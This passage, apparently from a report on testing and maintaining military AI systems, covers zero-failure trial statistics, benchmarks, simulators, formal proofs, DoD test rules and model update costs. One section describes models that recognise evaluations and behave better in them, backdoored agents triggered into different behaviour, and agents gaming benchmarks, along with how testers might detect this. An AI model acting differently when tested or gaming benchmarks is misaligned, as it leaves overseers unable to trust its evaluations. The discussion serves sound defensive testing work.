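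But pilots who never had to take over provide no evidence of how well they would have done so. They were also trained for this one job, sat in the aircraft and had an automatic system that would stabilise it before handing it to them. Gray's description of a safety trip suggests how much these advantages matter. He said the pilot has to "almost take a breath" because the situation still seems to be getting worse before it slowly improves. Someone who took the controls at that moment could easily interfere with the recovery.

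The F-16 incident of 2016 shows the limits of outside supervision. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, recognised the danger and ordered a recovery three times by radio. The orders had no effect because the student, the only person who could act on them, was unconscious. The drone operator in the European case study has a similar problem after her link fails. The European Defence Agency also warns that operators may not know which level of autonomy is active or when they can take control back, and that trying to find out adds to their workload.

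The cases support human takeover only when the person is already paying attention, has a working link and receives a stable system. An officer supervising a dozen trucks late at night may meet none of these conditions. The headquarters could require each truck to reach a safe state by itself and stay there for at least 60 seconds before it needs any human input. Testers would then send alerts at random times to officers several hours into a shift, and record how long they took to make the first correct decision and how often their first decision was wrong. If a truck needs an answer within five seconds, the safety argument should not depend on anyone giving one.

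## Testing and deciding how much evidence is enough

Several of the example requirements specify a number of trials, such as 299 stop commands without a failure. That number comes from a formula that holds only if the trials resemble real use and do not influence one another. Tests of generative AI often break both conditions, so a reviewer has to examine how the supplier ran the trials as closely as how many it ran.

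### What each kind of test can show

Testers usually begin with cheap, repeatable methods and move on to slow, realistic ones.

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Which of two versions does better on the same set of problems | How an agent performs over a long task, or on unfamiliar problems |
| Simulation | How often the system fails across thousands of variations, including dangerous ones | The effect of anything the simulator leaves out |
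| Red-team exercise | That a weakness exists, and what it takes to exploit it | That no other weakness exists |
| Field trial | Whether the system works with real sensors, links and terrain | The rate of rare failures, because trials are few |
| Operational test | Whether ordinary users complete realistic missions with it | Performance elsewhere, or after the system or the enemy changes |

The early stages help testers decide what to cover in the few trials they can run later. If 10,000 simulated runs show that the planning assistant fails mostly when two depots lose contact at once, the field trial should include that situation. But a trial that concentrates on weak points cannot measure the overall failure rate, so testers need one set of trials to look for faults and another, drawn at random from expected conditions, to estimate how often faults occur.

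Generative models complicate every method because the same request can produce a different answer each time. Suppose two assistants each score 90 on a benchmark of 100 routing problems. One always fails the same ten problems, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any problem on each attempt. Testers cannot distinguish them from a single run. If they run every problem ten times, the first assistant solves 90 problems in all ten runs, but the second solves only about 35. The first may be usable if the officer can recognise the ten kinds of problem it gets wrong, but every plan from the second needs to be checked.

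Testers should also vary the wording of prompts. Mobility Engineering's *Quantifying Generative AI in Defense Applications* notes that a slight rewording or a change in word order can produce a completely different answer. Testers also have to use the same settings as the fielded system, since most models have a setting that controls how random the output is.

### The zero-failure test

A system's reliability, R, is the share of trials in which it succeeds over the long run. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is R^n. A buyer who wants confidence C needs enough trials that a system with reliability R would have at most a 1 − C chance of passing:

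R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the smallest sufficient number of trials is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

Demonstrating 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up), and demonstrating 99.9% takes 2,995. Each additional nine of reliability multiplies the number of trials by about ten. Raising confidence adds far fewer, since going from 95% to 99% confidence at 99% reliability increases the number from 299 to 459.

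A 95% confidence level limits an inadequate product's chance of passing the test to about 5%, but it doesn't give the chance that a product that passed is adequate. Suppose a buyer who requires 99% reliability tests 100 products, of which 90 have a reliability just below 99% and ten have 99.9%. About 4.5 of the inadequate products will pass by luck, along with about 7.4 of the good ones, so more than a third of the products that pass will be inadequate. A buyer with reason to doubt the whole market should therefore require more than 95% confidence.

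The test can also reject good products. One with 99.9% reliability has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The buyer can reduce this risk by running 473 trials and allowing one failure, which keeps the confidence at 95% and lets the same product pass 92% of the time. Both sides have to agree on the rule beforehand. If a supplier may restart the 299 trials after each failure, a product with exactly 99% reliability has a 22% chance of passing within five attempts, compared with 5% in a single attempt.

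### Why long missions break the formula

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but an agent carries its memory from one decision to the next. If it misreads a map in the first hour, every later route may be wrong for the same reason. Likewise, thirty correct routes in a calm mission may all reflect the same easy map. Thirty decisions from one mission therefore provide much less evidence than thirty from separate missions.

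Statisticians who survey people in groups, such as households, have a rough correction for this:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of decisions in each mission, and ρ measures how alike those decisions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all succeed or fail together). Suppose a supplier reports 300 correct routing decisions, 30 from each of ten missions, and ρ is 0.2. The effective number of trials is 300 / 6.8, or about 44, which supports a reliability of 93%, not 99%. If nobody knows ρ, the cautious choice is to count each mission as one trial, and ten missions without a failure support a reliability of only 74%.

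Counting whole missions makes testing slow. At 72 hours each, 299 missions would take 897 days on one simulator, or about a month on 30 simulators. A team that doesn't have the time or simulators for this should claim less, for example by limiting the assistant to 12-hour runs.

Trials also have to represent the conditions of use. If two depots lose contact in 5% of real missions and the assistant always fails when they do, a system with 95% reliability can get a perfect score on a test that omits this situation. Spreading the trials across conditions helps, but it leaves less evidence about each one. Dividing 299 trials among ten conditions leaves about 30 for each, enough to support only 90% reliability in any one condition.

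### Benchmarks, simulators and the field

Even a large number of well-chosen trials can mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance. In AI Forge's challenge on predictive evaluation, DARPA states that today's static benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance" because they leave out the complexity of operations and because capable agents can game them after learning that they are being tested. DARPA supplies no measurements to support either reason.

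DARPA wants researchers to build interventional tests, in which the tester changes the conditions or instructions while the system is working. Ordinary benchmarks only mark the system's answer to a complete problem. For example, a tester might close a road after a planning assistant has sent out its first convoy, or give the assistant two contradictory orders, and observe how the plan changes. DARPA also asks for realistic scenarios in which the system's actions affect what happens next, and for estimates of rare, catastrophic failures as well as average performance.

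Breaking a rare failure into stages can make it easier to estimate. For instance, a convoy might reach the forbidden bridge only if the assistant proposes that route and the program that screens its requests also fails. Testers can show with 95% confidence that each failure has a probability below 1% by running 299 trials of each stage without a failure. If the two failures are independent, their combined probability is below 0.01%, with at least 90% confidence. Showing that directly with 95% confidence would take 29,956 trials without a failure. But a map that puts the bridge in the wrong place would make both the assistant and the program fail, so testers have to look for such shared causes before multiplying the probabilities.

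Simulators mislead by omission. More simulated flights would not have revealed, for example, that the early X-62A simulations left out the aircraft's structural limits.

Testers can check a simulator by running some of the same scenarios in the field. Suppose the simulator predicts that 97% of fuel deliveries will arrive on time, and in a field trial 16 out of 20 do. If the prediction were right, a result that bad would occur less than 0.3% of the time, so the simulator is almost certainly too optimistic. A result that agrees with the prediction is much weaker evidence. If the true rate were 90%, all 20 deliveries would still arrive on time in about one trial in eight, so a short trial can't establish that a simulator is accurate to within a few percentage points.

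US agencies are trying to buy better tools for this work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) covers MYSTIC DEPOT, a request to industry for software that can run the same tests on any supplier's model. The agencies want it to simulate failing networks reproducibly, automate hostile prompts and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. They also want benchmarks with "gaming resistance". The comparison with people alone would be especially useful to the headquarters, because nobody can show that the assistant improves on planning by hand without it.

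### Models that recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked them to tell which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

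A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. A model can also behave differently without recognising a test, as Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents did when a trigger appeared. Whatever causes the difference, the acceptance test may sample behaviour that the unit will not see in the field.

This undermines the zero-failure formula, because more trials of the same kind do not help. If an agent recognises 80% of the test scenarios and behaves better in them, only about 60 of 299 trials provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, which is enough to support only 95% reliability. The testers would not know which 60 these were, or that there was a problem.

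A buyer can measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use by mixing test scenarios with real logs from the headquarters and asking the model to separate them. If it can, the testers should find out what gives the tests away, which might be tidy place names, round fuel figures or the absence of irrelevant messages. They can also insert test problems into ordinary work, with a clerk ready to block any resulting order. If an open-weight model is available, they could compare its activations in tests and in real use, although different activations need not mean different behaviour.

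### Mathematical guarantees: AIQ and CLARA

Testing can only sample a model's behaviour. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme is looking for theory that would cover untested cases. Its hypothesis, as stated in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, is that mathematical foundations, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. The theory should also predict when a capability will or will not appear, and why.

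GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* describes three levels of ambition for the programme: specific problems, classes of problems and "natural classes" of problems. For the planning assistant, a guarantee at the first level might cover one fuel calculation for one route. At the second, it might cover all such calculations up to a certain length. The buyer would most like a guarantee about resupply planning in general, but nobody has yet defined that class precisely enough to prove anything about it.

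One group of AIQ researchers develops theories that predict a model's outputs within stated bounds, and another checks the predictions. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's $3.7 million contract to do this checking. Its software, MAGNET, compares each theory's predictions with the behaviour of full-scale models on large datasets, and generates difficult problems from outside the original domain. Kitware also proposes "evaluation cards" that record the claim, its limits and the test conditions before the evaluation, as a kind of agreement between developer and evaluator. Buyers could adopt this practice now to stop suppliers from redefining success after seeing the results.

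AIQ has so far shown little that a buyer could use. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a 2026 conference talk on the programme's first year, AIQ's manager, Shafto, says current evaluation has "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He says he will highlight promising directions, but his summary reports no guarantee for any model. Kitware's December 2025 account describes tools and plans, and it also has no results from testing a theory.

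CLARA, a newer DARPA programme, would change how the system is built instead of trying to predict how an existing one will behave. It combines machine learning, which handles many kinds of input but is hard to explain, with automated reasoning, in which a program derives conclusions from explicit rules and can show every step. Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists supply chains and planning military courses of action among the example uses. One group of teams will develop the combined methods, and another will develop a software library that lets those methods work together. Each project can receive up to $2 million over two phases, the first lasting 15 months and the second nine.

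In a resupply plan, a learned model might estimate from photographs that a bridge can carry 18 tonnes. A reasoning program would then apply the rule that no truck may exceed a bridge's limit, and reject a 20-tonne truck. An inspector can check the second step completely, but the answer may still be wrong if the 18-tonne estimate is wrong. CLARA teams will compare their methods with the best existing systems and take part in joint hackathons. Proposals were due in April 2026, so the first phase will last until at least July 2027. No results are public.

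### What a formal proof covers

Both programmes depend on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds in every case, not just those tested. A proof needs a precise description of the system, a precise statement of the property and a list of assumptions. The program that blocks the forbidden bridge is a good candidate because it's short and its rule is exact. Engineers could prove that it blocks every request naming that bridge, whatever the language model writes.

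The proof would not show that every request goes through the program, though engineers can prove that separately if they can describe all the assistant's connections. It also would not show that the database gives the bridge its correct name, which is a fact about the world that somebody has to check and keep checking. It would not show that avoiding the bridge is wise either. That is a judgement, like whether the plan serves the commander's intent, and producing proofs faster will not help because there is no exact statement to prove.

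Engineers can prove some properties of learned components. For a small neural network, they can prove that the output stays within a set range for every input in a defined region, for example that a steering command never exceeds 20 degrees. Scaling this up to a language model is difficult, and defining the region of "all reasonable depot reports" is harder still. Proof is therefore most useful for the simple parts around the model, where it rules out failures that testers would otherwise have to look for. Testers can then focus the remaining trials on the quality of the plans and on the people who use them.

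### What official guidance requires

The US Department of Defense distinguishes between developmental tests, which check during development whether a product meets its specification, and operational tests, which check whether typical users can carry out their missions with it. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are unpredictable, small changes in input can alter those outputs, and developers change the configuration quickly. The guidebook recommends formal methods as a complement to physical tests and leaves generative AI to later editions. The department issued a companion guidebook for autonomous systems in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025).

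The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets stricter rules for operational tests, and the most useful ones concern data. Developers train the model on one dataset, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure performance consistently. The testers keep a fourth, independent dataset that the developers never see. It must share no examples with the others, include unfamiliar conditions and allow for erroneous inputs. The manual also expects this dataset to grow over time, which is important because a supplier who receives a score after every attempt gradually learns what it contains.

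The manual suggests judging a dataset by how much it differs from the training data and how closely it resembles the operational environment. Both measures are necessary, because photographs of the driverless truck's training track taken a day later would be far too similar to the old ones, while photographs from another continent would be very different but might be irrelevant. Testers also have to assess whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly.

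The manual tells testers to work with the programme manager to secure contractual access to the training data, the model's parameters and the training methods, in enough detail to check the developer's results. A supplier of a closed model is unlikely to hand these over. If it refuses, the buyer would have to rely on test problems the supplier has not seen and on limits around the model.

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The 2024 version was still in force without changes in July 2026, according to *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of its rules. The department therefore has no operational test manual written for the models most AI agents use, even though it is introducing agents for its commanders. Test teams can borrow the manual's rules on hidden data and human users, but nobody is required to apply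 them to the planning assistant.

Congress has required a department-wide framework with performance standards and testing procedures for AI models (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026)). The framework is due by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The department must then assess its major AI systems by 2028 (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025)).

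Britain's closest equivalent, JSP 936, does cover generative AI. It leaves the required figure to the risk owner, so a British team must choose the number of trials itself and could use the zero-failure formula to justify its choice.

### A smaller test office

Rules for operational testing need people to enforce them. In the United States, that is mainly the job of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office to cut its workforce and to drop functions that the law did not require or that others duplicated.

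*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects. The authorised civilian posts in its table add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the testing office has recovered some of the loss. A letter to the secretary from Democratic critics (Office of Senator Warren (2026)) gives the fall as 126 to 30. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, which GAO attributes to several causes.

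Staff at the shrinking office told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. These accounts don't show how many faults the office missed. The office also lost access to test data for about two months because work stopped on the contract of the outside institute that managed the data. A buyer can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of all test records.

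The department argued that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, and GAO agrees that they streamlined some processes. The savings would have to be weighed against faults that testers miss, which may not appear for years. Oversight is most limited on the middle tier of acquisition, the fast route for buying weapons. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that only 15 of the roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's list in February 2026. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

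Outsiders can also see less of what the office finds. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported in August that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. A buyer who wants evidence from a similar system may now have to request it through official channels.

The department is also short of specialists in responsible AI. It had filled three of their ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 actions in its plan were unfinished in April (Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026)). When GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten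 projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common this is across the department, but the answers suggest that a monitoring requirement should specify who will do the monitoring and who will pay for it.

### Assembling and reviewing an assurance case

Test results, proofs and user trials support different claims, and an assurance case sets out how they combine. For the planning assistant, the main claim might be that it's acceptable for planning the resupply of up to eight units in one region, provided that an officer approves each plan. That claim would rest on at least five others:

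1. No movement request can break the officer's limits. The evidence is a proof about the screening program and a check that no message can bypass it.
2. The plans are at least as good as those of human planners. The evidence is a comparison on hidden problems, repeated several times each.
3. The officer can stop all the agents within ten seconds. The evidence is 299 independent trials on the delivered version.
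4. Officers notice bad plans in time. The evidence is a trial with real officers on a normal shift.
5. The tests resemble actual use. The evidence is a comparison between simulated and field results, with monitoring to detect later changes.

Good evidence for one claim cannot compensate for a lack of evidence for another, so even 3,000 successful stop commands would not show that officers notice bad plans.

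No common US standard defines how much evidence is enough. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) explains that each service sets its own rules on sample sizes, statistical methods and hostile test scenarios. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force system that predicts engine faults, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case. Courtney's complaint is fair, but a common standard should cover the form and quality of evidence without guaranteeing approval, because a ship's turbine may produce data unlike any in the original tests.

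Whatever the standard, a reviewer should send back a case that relies on any of the following:

- A percentage without the number of trials, failures and conditions. "100% success" in 20 trials supports a reliability of only 86%.
- Test problems that the developer has seen, or hidden ones that it has attempted many times.
- Hundreds of decisions from a few missions, counted as independent trials.
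- A passing result without a record of the earlier attempts.
- An average that conceals poor performance in one condition.
- A red team that "found nothing", with no account of its skills, access and time.
- A simulation that nobody has compared with the field.
- A proof whose assumptions nobody checks in service.
- Results from a different version of the model, unless the supplier can show why they still apply.

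A reviewer who rejects the case can sometimes still approve the system for limited use. If the supplier has tested only 12-hour runs, the headquarters can approve the assistant for runs of up to 12 hours, have the software enforce that limit, and extend it once the longer trials are complete.

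## Updating a fielded system and keeping its approval

An assurance case describes the version the testers examined, but the unit will probably be running a different one within months. If the headquarters updates its planning assistant every month, it has to show each time which test results still apply, but if it never updates, the test results gradually stop matching the conditions of use.

### The update cycle

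In *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), US Army officers Cruickshank and Kohtz explain that models need upkeep because they learn correlations from their training data that may not hold elsewhere. They give the example of a vehicle detector that fails in a town because it learned from pictures taken in the countryside, a change of setting that would not affect ordinary software.

Engineers distinguish between data drift, in which the inputs change, and concept drift, in which the right answer changes. A Navy specialist quoted by Latent AI, a supplier, gave an example of data drift when he or she said that the seabed looks different in the Red Sea than off Hawaii. If an enemy starts to move ammunition in civilian lorries, that is concept drift, because the lorries look the same but the correct label for them has changed.

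The table sets out one workable division of labour for the planning assistant.

| Step | Who does it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Trained soldiers in the unit | A delivery fails before anyone notices that plans have got worse |
| Detect drift | The same soldiers, using alarm limits set by a data scientist | Constant false alarms, or silence while errors rise |
| Diagnose | The unit and the contractor together | The fault returns after retraining |
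| Collect and label data | Soldiers who know the subject, with contractors for large batches | The new version repeats the labellers' mistakes |
| Retrain or replace | Soldiers for routine retraining, contractors for a new model | New cases improve and old ones get worse |
| Compare versions | The test team | Users discover changes that nobody announced |
| Retest | Testers independent of the developer | A new fault reaches the unit |
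| Authorise | The official who accepts the risk | Nobody knows who approved the running version |
| Release | System administrators | Two headquarters unknowingly run different versions |
| Roll back | System administrators, on the duty officer's order | The old version cannot read current data |

Monitoring needs two kinds of test. Running the assistant on the same planning problems every week can reveal that it has changed, for example because a supplier altered the model without notice. Because those problems stay the same, the headquarters also has to grade recent work to detect errors caused by changes in the world. Suppose an officer checks 50 of last week's plans, the assistant normally gets 5% wrong, and six or more bad plans trigger an alarm. A false alarm will occur in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. If the error rate rises to 15%, the alarm has a 78% chance of going off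 in the first week. If it rises only to 10%, the chance is 38% a week, so detection may take a month.

Maintainers should diagnose a fault before retraining the system, because retraining is often the wrong remedy. If a depot starts reporting fuel in gallons instead of litres, a programmer can correct the conversion in an hour. Retraining on the faulty reports could teach the assistant to plan around an error that somebody later fixes.

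The system's users can change too. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a US defence toolkit for responsible AI, tells teams to monitor for misuse and for users losing their skills. It also calls for procedures to deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways. A team should rehearse the rollback with current data, since the assistant's old version may misread notes the new one wrote to memory.

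### Who does the work and what it costs

Buyers have to think about upkeep early. Cruickshank and Kohtz cite an estimate that nearly 85% of a programme's operating and support costs are already determined when officials approve its requirements.

The officers consider three ways to divide the work between contractors and the Army. Leaving everything to contractors is the easiest to plan, but it becomes expensive if models need frequent retraining, which can mean daily in a changing or hostile environment. Renting a model through a supplier's interface also requires a connection and can become very expensive with heavy use. If the Army did all the work itself, it would need more data scientists than it may have. The officers therefore recommend a hybrid in which contractors design the tests and retraining procedures and replace old models, while soldiers handle the frequent monitoring and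 retraining. Armies already divide vehicle repair similarly between field units and central depots.

Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024), in *Planning for AI Sustainment*, put prices on this proposal. Their example is a threat-recognition system on the vehicles of one armoured brigade, with a single model that detects objects in one type of imagery. Each year the brigade goes to a major training centre once and holds one or two exercises of its own. The cost formula is simple:

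yearly cost = sum, over all models and tasks, of hourly rate × hours per event × events per year

The table applies their contractor rates to the training-centre visit.

| Task | Hours at a brigade exercise | Hours at the training centre | Hourly rate at the training centre | Cost at the training centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 32 | 40 | $80 | $3,200 |
| Data collection and labelling | 120 | 320 | $75 | $24,000 |
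| Data monitoring | 80 | 160 | $80 | $12,800 |
| Model monitoring | 80 | 160 | $80 | $12,800 |

The total is $52,800, of which labelling accounts for 45% and retraining for 6%, so faster computers would save very little. At brigade exercises, monitoring is always necessary, but retraining and labelling may not be. Once a year, a senior data scientist also spends about 180 hours renewing and certifying the model, which costs $21,600 at $120 an hour.

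In the hybrid version, a captain retrains the model and a staff sergeant handles monitoring and labelling, with some outside help. Contractors still handle the annual renewal. This saves one brigade more than $1 million over 20 years. For nine brigades, phased in and out over the same period, using only contractors costs about $30.2 million, and the hybrid saves about $11.6 million, or 38%. In their slides, Cruickshank and Kohtz estimate that model upkeep could make up a third of all sustainment costs if contractors did everything.

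These figures are estimates, not records of spending, and the officers warn that the hours for renewal especially "could vary wildly". They value soldiers' time at salary plus $4 or $5 an hour for training. That leaves out pensions, housing and the other work the captain would have done, so it probably overstates the saving. But the contractor rates are industry medians, and a defence contractor may charge more.

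The biggest uncertainty is how often the work is needed. The model is based on a peacetime training calendar, but the officers expect that a unit's surroundings could change several times in one operation. At the training-centre rates, each extra round of labelling and retraining costs $27,200, so a monthly round would add about $326,000 a year. The estimate also has no separate item for retesting after each retraining.

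Generative models change the retraining problem in ways that Cruickshank and Kohtz left to future work. These models can handle many tasks without extra training, but users have to learn how to instruct them. Cruickshank and Kohtz expect fine-tuning to happen almost alongside normal use, which strengthens their case for doing it within the service. Labelling would also be harder for the planning assistant, because writing a good resupply plan takes an experienced planner, while almost anyone can mark a tank in a photograph. If the assistant uses a closed model, the unit may be unable to retrain it, and most of the effort will go into revising instructions and testing whatever the supplier releases.

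### How quickly armed forces update models

The US Navy has the best-documented update times. Taylor (2024), in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*, reported that operators of the Navy's Lionfish underwater drone used to pull out the software and mail it to engineers, who returned it six months later. Project AMMO began in 2022 to speed up such updates for mine-hunting drones. These drones can now receive a new model remotely when they surface, so the Navy does not have to take them out of the water.

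*Arize Ai*, a catalogue entry from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, describes the steps for updating a drone's AI model. Engineers monitor the model, retrieve data from the drone, retrain the model, convert it to run on the drone's hardware, validate it and send it back. Testers need to check the converted version because conversion can slightly change a model's output.

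In a Navy exercise in autumn 2023, the new tools cut update time by 97%, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Defense and Munitions reported longer times of two weeks for retraining and two weeks for deployment. Domino, the main software supplier, reports in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that retraining has fallen from 12 months to six days, and deployment from six months to six days. If deployment follows retraining, an update takes 12 days, although Domino also calls it a six-day cycle.

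gCaptain reports that a Navy official put deployment at less than a week, which supports the company's claim. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (2026) covers a follow-on contract worth up to $99.7 million and notes that the Navy had no immediate comment on it. The improvement in speed is credible, but these accounts don't report how many mines the models found or missed before and after an update, or how much testing each update received.

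At the RIMPAC exercise in summer 2026, two US Navy helicopters dropped floating microphones to listen for an undersea threat. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes how operators on the ground labelled a new sound, retrained the model and sent a small update to the crew by encrypted link. Lockheed Martin reports an even shorter time here, less than five minutes for each retraining, though that covers only one step of the update cycle. A team could replay thousands of stored recordings through the new model in a few more minutes to check that it still recognised older sounds, but a planning assistant that has to run for 72 hours can't be tested that quickly.

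Ukraine's developers adapt quickly partly because they keep their models small. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says they prefer small models trained on small datasets. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that developers usually start from free open-source models and retrain them on battle data, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone. Zvook, a system that detects drones by sound, can learn to recognise a new type from a week of data, according to *Engines of war*, an article that draws on the CSIS research.

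A narrow model is easy to retrain, but it needs replacing more often and in more versions. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, found that developers tune guidance modules to a specific airframe, so units cannot swap them between drones in the field. Models for ground robots are even harder to keep up to date, because fighting constantly changes the terrain they have to learn. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose drones steer themselves over the last 500 metres, tests them every day. Neither source measures how long it takes to get an updated model into use at the front after a new threat appears, so a buyer cannot use this Ukrainian evidence to set an update time in a contract.

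### Knowing what changed

A tester who receives a new version first has to establish what has changed. In AI Forge's challenge on provenance, DARPA asks for a verifiable record of a system's history from training to deployment. The record should show exactly what is running, which parts were written by people and which by AI, what has changed since the last version, and how the risk has changed.

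The second question arises because AI agents now write code, produce artificial training data and fine-tune other models. An agent that generates 5,000 practice reports for the planning assistant might give every depot perfect records, and the fine-tuned assistant could then overestimate the reliability of real depots. Without a record of where the reports came from, an investigator would be unlikely to find the cause.

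DARPA suggests using a cryptographic signature to show that the file at the headquarters is the one the supplier approved, a registry to keep approved files, and a reproducible training process so that another team can rebuild the model from the same data and code. These tools establish a model's identity and origin, but they don't show that it plans well.

DARPA therefore also wants behavioural "diff testing", which compares what two versions do. For a generative model, testers need to know how much one version's behaviour varies between runs. They might run the old assistant twice on 200 problems and find that it chooses different routes on 24 of them. If the new version differs from the old on 26, that is little sign of a change. If it differs on 80, the testers should look at which routes changed and why. A small difference is reassuring only for the conditions the 200 problems cover.

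### Why repeated testing gets expensive

Testing this one requirement takes 299 stop trials per update, or 299 × 240 = 71,760 trials over 20 years of monthly updates. If the assistant runs for an average of 36.5 hours before each stop command, each update needs about 10,900 hours of running time, enough to occupy 65 simulators for a week.

Repeating the test for each update also leads to more wrong decisions by chance. Even if all 240 updates were 99.9% reliable, testers would reject about 62 of them. If 24 of the updates were just below the required 99%, about one of those would pass by chance.

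### Four ways to reduce the burden

The cheapest option is to test only what changed. A new map format affects the program that reads maps and should not affect the stop button. The headquarters could also copy the X-62A's fixed safety monitor by using a conventional program outside the model to cut off the agents' messages and tools. After a model update, a few dozen trials might be enough to confirm that the program was still connected to every agent. The buyer has to ask for this separation in the original requirement, because adding it later may mean rebuilding the system. Testing only what changed can miss a hidden connection between parts, for example if a new model starts subagents in a way the stop program cannot detect. The method also fails for the model's own behaviour, because retraining can change any part of it.

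Testers can also reuse old evidence by giving it less weight. Suppose they count each trial of the previous version as half a trial, each trial of the one before as a quarter, and so on. About 150 new trials per update then maintain the equivalent of 299, and the 20-year total falls to about 36,000. The right weight is a matter of judgement. Half may be reasonable after retraining on a few hundred new examples, but it could be zero for a completely new foundation model. Small losses can also add up. If testers accept a drop of 0.2 percentage points each month because it looks negligible, the assistant will be 2.4 points worse after a year. They should therefore compare each version with both its predecessor and the version that first won approval.

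In a staged release, one headquarters receives the update before the others. It can first run the new version in the background while testers compare its plans with those that officers actually use. This provides realistic evidence at little cost, but it can easily miss rare faults. If the new version makes a dangerous error in one in 1,000 plans, there is an 82% chance that none will appear in the first 200. Results from a quiet sector may also not apply to a busy one. In a multi-agent system, old and new versions may misinterpret each other's messages while both are in use.

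US defence systems normally need an authorisation to operate, in which an official accepts the security risk of running a system on a network. Under continuous authorisation, the official instead approves the team, its automated tests and its monitoring, and updates that pass through this process don't need separate approval. This removes waiting time, but updates still need to be tested. The main risk is that the automated tests become the only standard. An update could pass every security scan and still make the assistant's plans worse, because a security authorisation doesn't assess military usefulness. The official also has to keep checking the process and be ready to suspend it.

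US policy limits how far such an approval can extend for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, as quoted in the toolkit, requires a new senior review for a variant of an approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what the earlier review approved. A continuous process therefore needs a list of changes that automatically send an update back to a person for review. For the planning assistant, the list could include a new foundation model, a new tool or permission to send orders without an officer's approval.

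### The 30-day goal

US policy now puts pressure on all of these steps. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to make arrangements with suppliers that enable the latest models "to be deployed within 30 days of public release". This is to be a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy lists testing, certification and authorisations to operate among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by law, which could include some of the department's own testing rules. The strategy also calls for rapid reciprocity, in which one organisation accepts another's authorisation, even though the two may use the system in different conditions.

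GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the latest models "must be deployed" within 30 days. The strategy itself requires the department to be able to deploy them that quickly, but doesn't order every unit to switch. A headquarters could therefore receive a new model within the deadline, use it for low-risk work and keep the old one for resupply plans until testing is complete.

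The department argues for speed because it sees military AI as a race. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and that models are becoming more robust as well as more capable. Delay does carry risks. A mine-hunting drone that cannot recognise a new mine is dangerous even if the Navy tested the old model thoroughly, and units that keep using an old language model are still exposed to its known weaknesses.

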